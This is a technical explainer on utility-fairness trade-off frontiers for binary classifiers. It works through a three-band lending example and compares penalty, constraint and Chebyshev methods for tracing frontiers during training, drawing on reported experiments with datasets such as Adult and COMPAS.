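# Learning Utility-Fairness Frontiers for Binary Classifiers During Training, and What Such Frontiers Do Not Prove

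## What is a utility-fairness frontier for a binary classifier?

A binary classifier is a rule that gives each case one of two answers, such as granting or refusing a loan, or detaining or releasing a defendant before trial. Its utility is how well it serves whoever makes the decisions, and its fairness here is how evenly it treats groups such as women and men. The two often conflict. A utility-fairness frontier is the set of best available compromises between them, where improving one means giving up some of the other.

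D = 1 denotes the positive decision and D = 0 the negative one. A positive decision may be unwelcome to the person it affects. For example, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies pretrial hearings, where D = 1 means detention. The decision maker wants D to match an outcome Y, also 0 or 1, that is not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay. The decision maker knows a set of features x, such as income and past defaults. A protected attribute A, such as sex or race, divides the population into groups, and two groups, 0 and 1, are enough for this discussion. A rule is group-aware if it takes A as an input and group-blind otherwise.

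The success probability p(x) is the share of people with features x for whom Y = 1. It is a property of the population, and a trained model only estimates it. A decision rule d(x) is the probability that someone with features x gets the positive decision, so d(x) = 0.4 means a 40 per cent chance. Most rules in use are deterministic, with d(x) always 0 or 1, but the theory also requires randomised rules.

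Each decision ends in one of four ways, depending on D and Y. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, attach a value u_ij to decision i with outcome j, which makes the expected utility from a person with features x

d(x) · [p(x)·u₁₁ + (1 − p(x))·u₁₀] + (1 − d(x)) · [p(x)·u₀₁ + (1 − p(x))·u₀₀].

The utility of a rule is the average of this value over the population. Accuracy is the utility when correct decisions count 1 and errors count 0. Accepting someone is then correct with probability p and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − p, so accepting is better on average whenever p is above one half. Assigning different values to the outcomes can change this cut-off. In one example from Wilms and Heitz, a good acceptance counts 1, a bad one counts −0.5 and a refusal counts 0, which lowers the best cut-off to one third.

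For fairness there are several scores in common use. The selection-rate gap compares how often the two groups get the positive decision:

|P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0)|.

A gap of zero is demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it on two grounds. A lender could pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, and parity would hold as long as the percentages matched. And where the groups differ in how often Y = 1, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people with the good outcome and asks for equal true positive rates. The corresponding score is

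|P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)|.

Under equal opportunity, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and a perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion. Positive predictive value conditions on the decision instead of the outcome. It is P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A), the share of accepted people in each group who repay, and the gap between groups is also a fairness score. Baumann (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, analyses what a decision maker should do when that gap has to be zero.

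All three scores compare group averages, so they can miss how decisions affect individuals. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate tradition of individual fairness, which asks that similar people get similar decisions, and explains that closing a group gap can violate this requirement. The selection rate also treats a positive decision as equally beneficial to everyone who gets it. Wilms and Heitz give the counterexample of a medical treatment with severe side effects, which helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not.

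One classifier dominates another when it scores at least as well on both utility and fairness and strictly better on at least one. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) state this for accuracy and the selection-rate gap, where the dominating classifier has either higher accuracy and no larger gap, or a smaller gap and no lower accuracy. A classifier is Pareto-optimal when no classifier under consideration dominates it, so its status depends on which classifiers are considered. A classifier can be Pareto-optimal among linear classifiers but dominated once nonlinear ones are included.

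### A worked example

Suppose a lender sorts applicants from two equally large groups into three score bands, and knows only each applicant's band and group.

| Band | p | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | 50% | 25% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 25% | 25% |
| Bottom | 0.3 | 25% | 50% |

For accuracy alone, the lender should accept everyone with p above one half, which means the top and middle bands in both groups. Refusing someone in the bottom band is right with probability 0.7, so the accuracy is

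- group 1: 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.725
- group 0: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.700
- overall: (0.725 + 0.700) / 2 = 0.7125.

No rule that uses only these features is more accurate. Its error of 0.2875 is the Bayes error, the population average of the smaller of p and 1 − p. But the lender accepts 75 per cent of group 1 and 50 per cent of group 0, a selection-rate gap of 0.25.

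If the lender now refuses the middle band in group 1 and changes nothing in group 0, each of those refusals is right with probability 0.4, whereas each acceptance was right with probability 0.6. Accuracy in group 1 drops to 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.675, and overall accuracy drops to (0.675 + 0.700) / 2 = 0.6875. Both groups now have a selection rate of 50 per cent, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity, but its overall accuracy is 2.5 percentage points lower.

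For anything in between, the lender can hold a lottery in group 1's middle band and accept each person there with probability q. The gap becomes 0.25q. Accuracy becomes 0.6875 + ½ × 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4) × q, or 0.6875 + 0.025q. Since q is four times the gap,

accuracy = 0.6875 + 0.1 × gap, for gaps from 0 to 0.25.

No rule can beat this line. Any other rule amounts to reversing some of the most accurate rule's decisions. Each reversal lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6 in the top band, 0.2 in the middle and 0.4 at the bottom, so by at least 0.2. Each group is half the population, so reversing the decisions on a share s of one group lowers overall accuracy by at least ½ × 0.2 × s = 0.1s and moves that group's selection rate by at most s. To reduce the gap from 0.25 to g, the lender must therefore reverse decisions on shares of the two groups that add up to at least 0.25 −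 g, which lowers accuracy by at least 0.1 × (0.25 − g). Accuracy is then at most 0.7125 − 0.1 × (0.25 − g) = 0.6875 + 0.1g, which is the line. The argument also covers lotteries if a decision reversed half the time counts as half a reversal. The frontier stops at a gap of 0.25 because a larger gap cannot increase accuracy further.

Every rule on this line applies a cut-off on p in each group, and rules of this form are optimal for many other populations and scores. The rules use group membership, and a lender who saw the band but not the group would face a worse trade-off.

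The lottery is needed because the score is coarse. Every deterministic rule in this population has a gap that is a multiple of 0.25, so without randomisation only the two end points of the line would remain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that p is spread smoothly from 0 to 1, with no cluster of people at exactly the same value. A deterministic rule can then meet each of the fairness criteria they study. They regard this as a weak condition, since an arbitrarily small amount of smoothing is enough to satisfy it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same assumption to estimate the best possible trade-off curve. But real scores often come in steps. COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, gives defendants whole numbers from 1 to 10.

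The line is a frontier for one fairness score, and the other scores behave differently on the same rules:

| Rule | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap | Predictive-value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two bands in both groups | 0.7125 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
| Top band in group 1, top two in group 0 | 0.6875 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Everyone | 0.5625 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The most accurate rule illustrates how these figures are calculated. In group 1, 62.5 per cent of people would repay (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.075), and 55 per cent would both repay and get a loan, so the true positive rate is 0.55 / 0.625 = 0.88. In group 0 it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Among accepted applicants, 0.55 / 0.75 = 73.3 per cent repay in group 1 and 70 per cent in group 0.

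Moving to demographic parity lowers group 1's true positive rate to 0.64, below group 0's, so the gap between the true positive rates shrinks but changes direction. The predictive-value gap triples because group 1's accepted applicants now all come from the top band. A lender who cared about equal opportunity would stop earlier, at q = 0.25, where both true positive rates are 0.70, accuracy is 0.69375, and the selection rates still differ by 0.0625.

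The classifier at the parity point violates individual fairness. It gives opposite answers to two applicants with the same 0.6 chance of repaying because they belong to different groups.

Changing the utility can change the frontier even more than changing the score. With the stakes from Wilms and Heitz's example, an accepted applicant is worth 1.5p − 0.5 to the lender: 0.7 in the top band, 0.4 in the middle and −0.05 at the bottom. The unconstrained rule stays the same. Refusing a quarter of group 1 lowers utility per applicant by ½ × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05. Accepting half of group 0's bottom band closes the gap just as well and lowers utility by only ½ × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.00625. With these stakes, the parity rule with the highest utility therefore gives extra loans to people in group 0 and takes none away, whereas the most accurate parity rule takes loans away from people in group 1.

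### Full, class and trained frontiers

The full frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal trade-offs when every decision rule on the given features is allowed, as in the example. Sakata and Fukuchi define it over all functions that map the features and the group to a probability. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) define a closely related limit, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach under given fairness constraints when the population is known exactly. Their framework allows the features to include or exclude the protected attribute, and the limit depends on that choice.

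A "full" frontier is therefore always relative to the features, and *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) defines its frontier for a given set of inputs. Worse inputs mean a worse frontier, however good the training. Wang and colleagues showed this by deleting data from two standard datasets, Adult (American census records, with income as the outcome) and COMPAS. They erased each feature value with probability 10 per cent in one group and up to 70 per cent in the other, filled the gaps with the most common value, and recomputed their estimate of the frontier. The estimate fell as they erased more of the second group's data.

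Nobody trains a classifier by searching through all functions. A practitioner picks a model class, such as linear classifiers or neural networks of a certain shape, and the class frontier contains the Pareto-optimal trade-offs within that class. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, write it as a function of the accuracy ψ that one insists on:

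τ*(ψ) = the smallest fairness violation Φ(h) among all h in the class H with accuracy(h) ≥ ψ.

Both quantities are defined over the whole population, not a sample. Since H is a subset of all rules, the class frontier can reach the full frontier but never go beyond it.

A classifier can be made fairer at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting records or altering labels. In-processing changes the training itself to account for fairness as well as accuracy, typically by adding a term to the quantity being minimised or by limiting unfairness. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, as Hardt and colleagues do with separate cut-offs for each group. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications and counted 123 that used pre-processing, 212 in-processing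 and 56 post-processing, with 70 combining approaches. Post-processing is easy to readjust when the desired trade-off changes, whereas in-processing usually requires training again. Sakata and Fukuchi nonetheless say that in-processing gives more efficient trade-offs, because post-processing can use only what the trained model has already extracted from the features. All three approaches produce a decision rule on the same features, so the same full frontier bounds them all.

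The trained frontier is the set of classifiers that an in-processing method returns, excluding any that another returned classifier dominates. In *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, Liu and Vicente (2020) build one with an algorithm that keeps a list of linear classifiers, improves them step by step and deletes the dominated ones after every round.

Taufiq and colleagues give two reasons why a trained frontier can fall short of the class frontier. The training data are finite, and training minimises a smooth surrogate for the error rate and the fairness score because gradient methods cannot handle the jumps in the real quantities. Measuring the frontier on a finite test sample adds further error. When Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same model on two test samples from COMPAS, one curve looked clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66. Sampling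 error can also make a trained frontier appear to lie beyond the true limit on a small test set. It cannot lie beyond that limit in the population, so Wang and colleagues treat the results of such methods as lower bounds on the best achievable accuracy.

The lender example shows how loose such a bound can be. Suppose a training method returned just two classifiers, one that accepts everyone (accuracy 0.5625, no gap) and one that accepts the top two bands in both groups (accuracy 0.7125, gap 0.25). Neither dominates the other, so both are on the trained frontier. But at a gap of zero, the full frontier has an accuracy of 0.6875, which is 12.5 percentage points higher than the trained frontier, and the two classifiers alone would not reveal this difference.

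## How does training with a fairness penalty or limit trace the frontier?

An ordinary training run produces one classifier. To trace a frontier, a practitioner trains many times and changes one number between runs. That number can be the size of a penalty on unfairness, a limit on unfairness, or a weight in a formula called Chebyshev scalarisation. The choice matters even for the lender with three score bands, where a penalty produces only the two ends of the frontier.

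Below, θ stands for the parameters of a classifier, such as the weights of a neural network, and training means choosing θ.

### A price on unfairness

The most common procedure minimises a weighted sum,

error(θ) + λ · unfairness(θ),

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of unfairness. Researchers call any method that turns several objectives into one number a scalarisation, and this one is linear scalarisation. It works as follows.

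1. Choose a list of values for λ. Nobody knows the useful range in advance, so the list often spans several orders of magnitude.
2. For each value, train a new classifier to minimise the sum.
3. Measure the error and unfairness of every classifier on data that training did not use.
4. Delete the dominated classifiers. The rest form the trained frontier.

Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observed that almost all fairness methods that act during training minimise an objective of this form. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still describes gradient-based scalarisation as the dominant approach for neural networks, because evolutionary search scales poorly to large networks.

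If λ is above zero and training finds the true minimum of the sum, the result is Pareto-optimal within the model class. Any classifier that dominated it would have a lower sum, which is impossible. The converse is false, because some Pareto-optimal classifiers do not minimise the sum for any λ, or only tie with others for the minimum.

The lender's frontier is an example of the tie. Written in terms of error, it is error = 0.3125 − 0.1 × gap, for gaps from 0 to 0.25, so along the frontier the weighted sum equals

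0.3125 + (λ − 0.1) × gap.

When λ is below 0.1, the sum shrinks as the gap grows, so its minimum is at a gap of 0.25. When λ is above 0.1, the minimum is at a gap of zero. At exactly 0.1 all the points tie, and the training software could return any of them. This happens because removing each unit of the gap loses the same amount of accuracy. A lender who tries a thousand values of λ but skips 0.1 therefore gets only two classifiers, the most accurate rule and the parity rule, and none of the lotteries in between.

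On a chart with unfairness on one axis and error on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Minimising the sum means sliding this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching an achievable point. If the frontier curves towards the origin, each slope touches it at a different place, so a sweep over λ traces the curve. If a stretch is straight, the line touches all of it at a single value of λ. If a stretch bulges away from the origin (is non-convex), minimising the sum never reaches it, because some point to one side of the bulge always has a lower sum. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) points out that linear scalarisation finds only the end points of a frontier that bulges outwards over its whole length.

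A variation on the lender example has such a bulge. Suppose another feature splits group 1's middle band into two equal halves, with success probabilities of 0.62 and 0.58, and the lender's model class contains only three rules, none of which uses a lottery. One rule accepts the whole middle band in group 1, one refuses all of it, and one refuses only the better half. The third rule is odd, but a restrictive model class can typically force such choices on its user. All three rules treat group 0 as before.

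| Rule for group 1's middle band | Error | Gap | Sum at λ = 0.05 | Sum at λ = 0.10 | Sum at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 0.2875 | 0.25 | 0.3000 | 0.3125 | 0.3250 |
| Refuse the 0.62 half | 0.3025 | 0.125 | 0.3088 | 0.3150 | 0.3213 |
| Refuse all | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The middle rule is on the class frontier because no rule in the class dominates it. But it beats "accept all" only if λ is above 0.12 and "refuse all" only if λ is below 0.08, so no value of λ lets it beat both.

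Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for a smooth curve. They minimise cos(x) while limiting sin(x), for x between 0 and π/2. The possible trade-offs form a quarter circle, and every point on it is Pareto-optimal. The weighted sum cos(x) + c · sin(x) is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an end, at x = π/2 when c is below 1 and at x = 0 when c is above 1. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example from fair decision-making with three Pareto-optimal policies, where linear scalarisation finds two and misses the one with the highest value.

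Lotteries between classifiers remove the non-convex stretches of the frontier for some fairness scores. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant and applies "accept all" on heads and "refuse all" on tails. The error is the average of the two errors, 0.3000, and the gap is 0.125, so this mixture dominates the rule that refuses the better half. Tossing a coin between any two classifiers averages their errors and their selection rates, and the resulting gap is at most the average of their gaps. A model class that contains all such mixtures therefore has no non-convex stretches in its frontier for the selection-rate gap, and the same argument works for the true-positive-rate gap. The full frontier includes randomised rules, so non-convex stretches for these two scores come from using deterministic model classes. Straight stretches can still occur with lotteries, as in the original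 example, and the weighted-sum solution still jumps there.

### A limit on unfairness

The alternative is to state how much unfairness is acceptable:

minimise error(θ) subject to unfairness(θ) ≤ ε.

Training with a limit on unfairness is called the ε-constraint method. The practitioner picks a series of limits, from zero up to the unfairness of the unconstrained classifier, and trains once for each. In the lender example, a limit of 0.10 leads to a lottery that accepts 40 per cent of group 1's middle band, with an accuracy of 0.6975. A limit of 0.05 lowers the acceptance rate to 20 per cent and the accuracy to 0.6925. Every point on the line has its own limit. In the version with three rules, any limit from 0.125 up to just below 0.25 selects the rule that the weighted sum could not reach.

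The ε-constraint method does not need convexity. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), which applies it to the scheduling of power plants, sets out the theory. If the solution for a given limit is unique, it is Pareto-optimal. If it is not unique, the solver may return a dominated classifier. For example, if two classifiers tie for the lowest error and have gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, a limit of 0.10 allows both, and the solver may return the one with the larger gap. Liu and Vicente used the ε-constraint method as the comparison for their own algorithm.

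The roles can also be swapped. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, minimise unfairness subject to

L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) · L(θ*),

where L is the training loss, θ* is the classifier trained without regard to fairness, and γ is the extra loss that the decision maker will tolerate. Their motive was legal. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can justify some disparity by business necessity, but has to cause as little of it as the performance requirement allows. The definition of the class frontier by Taufiq and colleagues, the smallest violation at a required accuracy, is a problem of this kind.

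Stating a limit is easy, but training a neural network to respect it takes extra machinery. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, keeps the weighted sum and adjusts its price as training goes on. After each step it updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (unfairness(θ) − ε)),

where η is a small step size, and then takes an ordinary gradient step on error(θ) + λ · unfairness(θ). The price rises while the classifier breaks the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

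Because the method still minimises a weighted sum at each step, it can run into the same jump. Take the lender with a limit of 0.10, and suppose that each step finds the best rule for the current penalty weight λ. When λ is below 0.1, the best rule has a gap of 0.25, so λ rises by 0.15η. When λ is above 0.1, the gap is zero, so λ falls by 0.10η. λ therefore keeps moving around 0.1 while the classifier switches between the two ends of the frontier. The classifier must spend 40 per cent of its time at the larger gap for the rises and falls to balance. A lender who kept all these classifiers and drew one at random for each applicant would have exactly the right lottery, with an average gap of 0.10. The reductions approach to fair classification returns a random mixture of this kind, but someone who keeps only the last classifier gets one of the two ends.

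Ramirez and colleagues encountered this problem in their cosine example, where the plain updates do not converge. They damped the changes in λ with a technique from control engineering and then recovered the correct solution at every limit they tested. Solutions to the problem with a limit can therefore lie on non-convex stretches of the frontier, but a particular algorithm may not find them.

Their main argument for limits is practical. A penalty weight has no meaning on its own, since it depends on the units of the two objectives and the shape of the trade-off, whereas a limit of 0.05 on the selection-rate gap means the same for every model. They tested this on a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights over six orders of magnitude. The 14 lowest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent,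 the six highest raised it to 75 per cent or more, and none gave an average of 70 per cent. The Lagrangian method did so with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, and reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. Its updates made each run about 5 per cent slower.

This evidence is strong for someone with a fixed target but weaker for someone tracing a frontier, who has to train many times anyway. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a penalty may suit a quantity that is one objective among several. But their sweep shows that the points can fall unevenly. Twenty runs gave a cluster at one end, another further along, and nothing between 54 and 75 per cent. They note that a finer grid might well have found a penalty weight that gave 70 per cent. A practitioner would therefore have to look for gaps in the frontier and train again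 with weights in between.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation also produces a single number, but it takes the larger of two weighted objectives instead of their sum:

minimise max{ (1 − λ) · R̃(θ), λ · Ũ(θ) }, for λ between 0 and 1.

R̃ and Ũ are standardised versions of the error and the unfairness. Without standardisation, an objective with a larger numerical scale would almost always be the larger one, and the other would have almost no influence. Wei and Niethammer, who brought this method into fair classification, standardise in three steps.

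1. Train with λ = 0, so that only the loss R counts, and record its lowest and highest values during training.
2. Train with λ = 1, so that only the unfairness U counts, and record its lowest and highest values.
3. Rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1, for instance R̃ = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

In most solutions the two weighted terms are equal, because otherwise the classifier could usually reduce the larger one by increasing the smaller one. Each λ therefore fixes a ratio between R̃ and Ũ, which defines a ray from the ideal point where both are zero. The solution is where that ray meets the frontier, whether the curve bends inwards or outwards.

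In the lender example, the standardised error along the frontier is 1 − 4 × gap and the standardised unfairness is 4 × gap. Setting (1 − λ)(1 − 4 × gap) equal to λ · 4 × gap gives

gap = (1 − λ) / 4.

Evenly spaced weights therefore give evenly spaced points on this frontier, and λ = 0.6 gives the lottery with a gap of 0.10. The method also finds the awkward rule in the class of three, which refuses the better half. At λ = 0.5, the larger weighted term is 0.3 for that rule and 0.5 for both "accept all" and "refuse all".

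The method has two weaknesses. Its solutions are only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other classifier is strictly better on both objectives at once. One that ties on error and has less unfairness may still exist. And the maximum of two functions has a kink where they cross, which is just where the solutions tend to be, and gradient methods handle kinks badly. A smoothed version avoids the kink by replacing the maximum with

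(1/τ) · log Σ exp(τ · weighted objective),

where the sum runs over the objectives. As τ grows, this comes closer to the true maximum.

### Surrogates for the error and the gap

The formulas so far use the true error rate and the true gap, but gradient methods cannot minimise either. A gradient method changes θ slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. A slight change usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the error and the gap stay the same and the gradient is zero. When someone crosses, both can jump. Zafar and colleagues describe this problem for the ratio of two groups' selection rates, which the "80 per cent rule" of American employment practice requires to be at least 0.8. The ratio is also a non-convex function of θ, so even if it were smooth, a method could stop at a solution that is not the best one.

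The usual substitute for the error rate is the logistic loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Zafar and colleagues proposed the decision-boundary covariance as a substitute for the gap. It follows from the selection-rate gap in three steps.

Let π be the share of people in group 1. The covariance between group membership A and the decision D is

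Cov(A, D) = E[(A − π) · D] = π(1 − π) · [P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0)],

because people in group 1 contribute with weight 1 − π and people in group 0 with weight −π. The selection-rate gap is therefore the absolute value of Cov(A, D), divided by the constant π(1 − π).

The decision D is 1 when the signed distance d_θ(x) from a person's features x to the decision boundary is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. This step from 0 to 1 causes the jumps.

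Replacing D with the distance itself removes them. Estimated from N training examples, the result is

(1/N) · Σ (A_i − Ā) · d_θ(x_i),

where Ā is the average of A in the data. For a linear classifier the distance term is θᵀx_i, so the covariance is a linear function of θ. Zafar and colleagues then minimise the training loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, and lower c step by step. Since this problem is convex, a solver can find its true minimum. They also note that it can be rewritten with a penalty in place of the limit. The finished classifier is group-blind, because A enters the training and not the decision.

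On the Adult and bank marketing datasets, lower covariance went with more equal selection rates in the training data, and the rates were equal when covariance was zero. In Adult, the fairer classifiers changed some men's predictions from positive to negative and some women's from negative to positive. In the bank data, they only changed positive predictions to negative, because that reduced accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues call each of their solutions Pareto-optimal, which is correct for training loss and covariance, the pair they optimise. That claim does not carry over to accuracy and the selection-rate gap, and they say they know the link between covariance and selection rates only from experiment.

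The link can fail badly. The covariance compares the groups' average distances from the boundary, not the shares of people on the positive side. Take two groups of four people with these scores:

- group 1: −3, 1, 1, 1
- group 0: −1, −1, −1, 3

Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero and the classifier looks perfectly fair, even though it accepts 75 per cent of group 1 and 25 per cent of group 0. Adding 2 to every score leaves the covariance at zero, but the classifier then accepts all of group 0 and still accepts 75 per cent of group 1.

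*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that the covariance does not depend on such a shift, although the shift decides how many people in each group get a positive decision. The paper also found that the surrogate has the least effect on complex models. The researchers trained a flexible kernel classifier using 1,000 training and test points from Adult, and varied both the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, which keeps a model simple. With weak regularisation, tightening the limit did not change the true gap. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to give a few people extreme scores, which corrects the average but changes hardly any decisions. A sweep over c with such a model could produce a neat curve of loss against covariance while the selection rates stay the same.

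Other surrogates suit other fairness measures or stay closer to the real quantity. A longer version of *Fairness Constraints* computes the covariance over a subset of people that depends on the fairness notion. For equal opportunity, the subset is people with the good outcome. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, replace the step from 0 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that limits how much any one person's score can contribute.

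An S-shaped curve stays closer to the actual decision, but it makes the problem non-convex again. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) gives an example using COMPAS, in which the selection rates of two groups must stay within a factor κ of each other. It replaces the decision with a score clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The constraint is still non-convex, so the experiments use a convex substitute such as log₄(1 + exp(xᵀw)), where w are the parameters of the linear classifier. This function equals the clipped score at the boundary, where both are one half, but it grows without bound for people far on the positive side, which brings back part of the problem that Lohaus and colleagues found.

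### Experiments with neural networks

Wei and Niethammer made an early attempt to trace a frontier with neural networks and Chebyshev scalarisation. They used the Adult dataset, once with gender and once with race as the protected attribute, and a set of recidivism records. For each of these three tasks, they split the data into training and test halves in 100 different ways and trained a network on each split with each of 15 values of λ, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This required 1,500 networks per task for each version of the training objective, each taking about half an hour to train.

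Their unfairness score was not the selection-rate gap. It estimates the causal effect of the protected attribute on the predicted probability, and gives most weight to people whose other features are about equally likely in either group. During training they applied the same estimate to a hidden layer of the network, either the last one or all of them. The comparison method was adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess the protected attribute from the classifier's prediction and the classifier learns to make this difficult. It also had 15 settings and 100 divisions of the data. After deleting the dominated networks, Wei and Niethammer counted the rest:

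| Method | Adult (gender) | Adult (race) | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, last hidden layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, all hidden layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Adversarial training | 13 | 9 | 27 |

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Chebyshev training optimized a version of the table's score, while the adversary optimized something else. Wei and Niethammer did not train with a weighted sum of the same two objectives, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the Chebyshev formula from that of a better-matched surrogate. The number of surviving networks also does not measure how good they are, since one excellent network can eliminate dozens of others. And because Wei and Niethammer pooled networks from 100 test sets, a favorable test set could help a network survive.

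Even the best method on Adult with gender kept only 44 of the 1,500 networks. Wei and Niethammer acknowledged that many weights gave nearly identical solutions and that the method often produced dominated ones. They attributed the dominated networks mainly to imperfect optimisation. The guarantees of all three procedures assume that training finds the true minimum, which it rarely does for a deep network.

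Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2021) argued in *Hybrid Neural Pareto Front (HNPF)* that each run of any scalarisation method gives at most one point on the frontier, and only if it reaches the global optimum. They also objected that Wei and Niethammer's method assumes, without justification, that the objectives add up to a constant. That objection seems mistaken, because in the formula the two weights add up to one and the objectives can take any values.

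More recent experiments allow a direct comparison of the two scalarisations, and the theoretical advantage of Chebyshev mostly fails to appear. Celik and colleagues trained the same kind of network with a weighted sum and with the smooth Chebyshev formula. They used networks that take the weights as an input, so that a single run covers many trade-offs. They scored each frontier by its relative hypervolume, which is the area that the returned classifiers dominate on a chart of error and unfairness, as a share of the largest area possible. On test data, averaged over five runs, the results were:

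| Dataset | Weighted sum | Smooth Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.849 | 0.776 |
| COMPAS | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Default (credit) | 0.922 | 0.897 |
| FairFace (photographs) | 0.701 | 0.734 |

The weighted sum was clearly better than the Chebyshev objective on Adult. On COMPAS and FairFace the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. These frontiers may have few non-convex stretches, or the Chebyshev objective may be so much harder to optimise that this outweighs its benefit. *AutoScale* (2025) reports a similar pattern from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. Linear scalarisation misses non-convex stretches in theory, but in large experiments it often matches or beats more elaborate methods, and the hard part is finding good weights.

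*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of limits. It used census data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict who earned more than $50,000, and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. Without any fairness term, the network had a test error of 20.9 per cent and a selection-rate gap of about 0.20. A standard Lagrangian method reduced the gap to about 0.12 but raised the error to 24.4 per cent. A smoothed variant had a gap of about 0.17 and an error of 22.3 per cent, and a penalty had a gap of about 0.18 and an error of 21.1 per cent. No result had both a lower error and a smaller gap than another, so on these two measures they look like points along a single trade-off. But the standard Lagrangian method also raised the score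 for unequal predictive values from 0.061 to 0.221, which a chart of error against selection rates would not show.

In another experiment, with marital status in Virginia as the protected attribute, Kliachkin and colleagues found penalties and limits comparable once they tuned both. The penalty needed more tuning, and its results were sensitive to λ. The penalty met the limits for all five groups on the training data but eventually broke one of them on the test data. The limits in the Oklahoma experiment also shifted somewhat between training and test data. A network trained with ε = 0.05 may therefore have a gap of 0.07 in use, so its place on the frontier has to be measured on fresh data. Kliachkin and colleagues add that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to converge for neural networks in general under fairness limits, because the functions involved are neither convex nor smooth and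 training uses only samples of them.

A penalty sweep can also look inefficient when judged by different objectives. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, trained logistic regressions to predict employment on three samples of census data, varying the weight of a fairness penalty from 10⁻⁶ to about 0.3. They plotted the loss for women against the loss for men. On all three samples, the penalised models fell well short of the best achievable combinations, so another model could have lowered the loss for at least one group without raising it for the other.

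This does not contradict the guarantee for weighted sums, because the objectives differ. The lender's parity rule has the same property. It is Pareto-optimal for accuracy and the selection-rate gap, but compared with the unconstrained rule it makes predictions worse for group 1 and better for nobody. Tanji and colleagues consider this a defect of penalties. Someone who values equal selection rates for their own sake would see it as a necessary sacrifice.

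Despite these problems, penalty sweeps remain in wide use, and they can work well on simple models. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that on COMPAS a penalty of λ = 0.3 reduced the selection-rate gap from 0.171 to 0.132, while accuracy fell from 0.681 to 0.678, well within the variation between runs. On larger models, each point takes a lot of compute. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies a penalty while pretraining a model that can make predictions for many different tables of data. The experiments used a separate pretraining run for each of four values of λ (0.1, 0.7, 10 and 25), and the curve also includes several checkpoints saved during training. These extra points required no additional training, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run does not minimise the weighted sum for any of the chosen values of λ, so the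 argument that a minimiser is Pareto-optimal does not apply to it.

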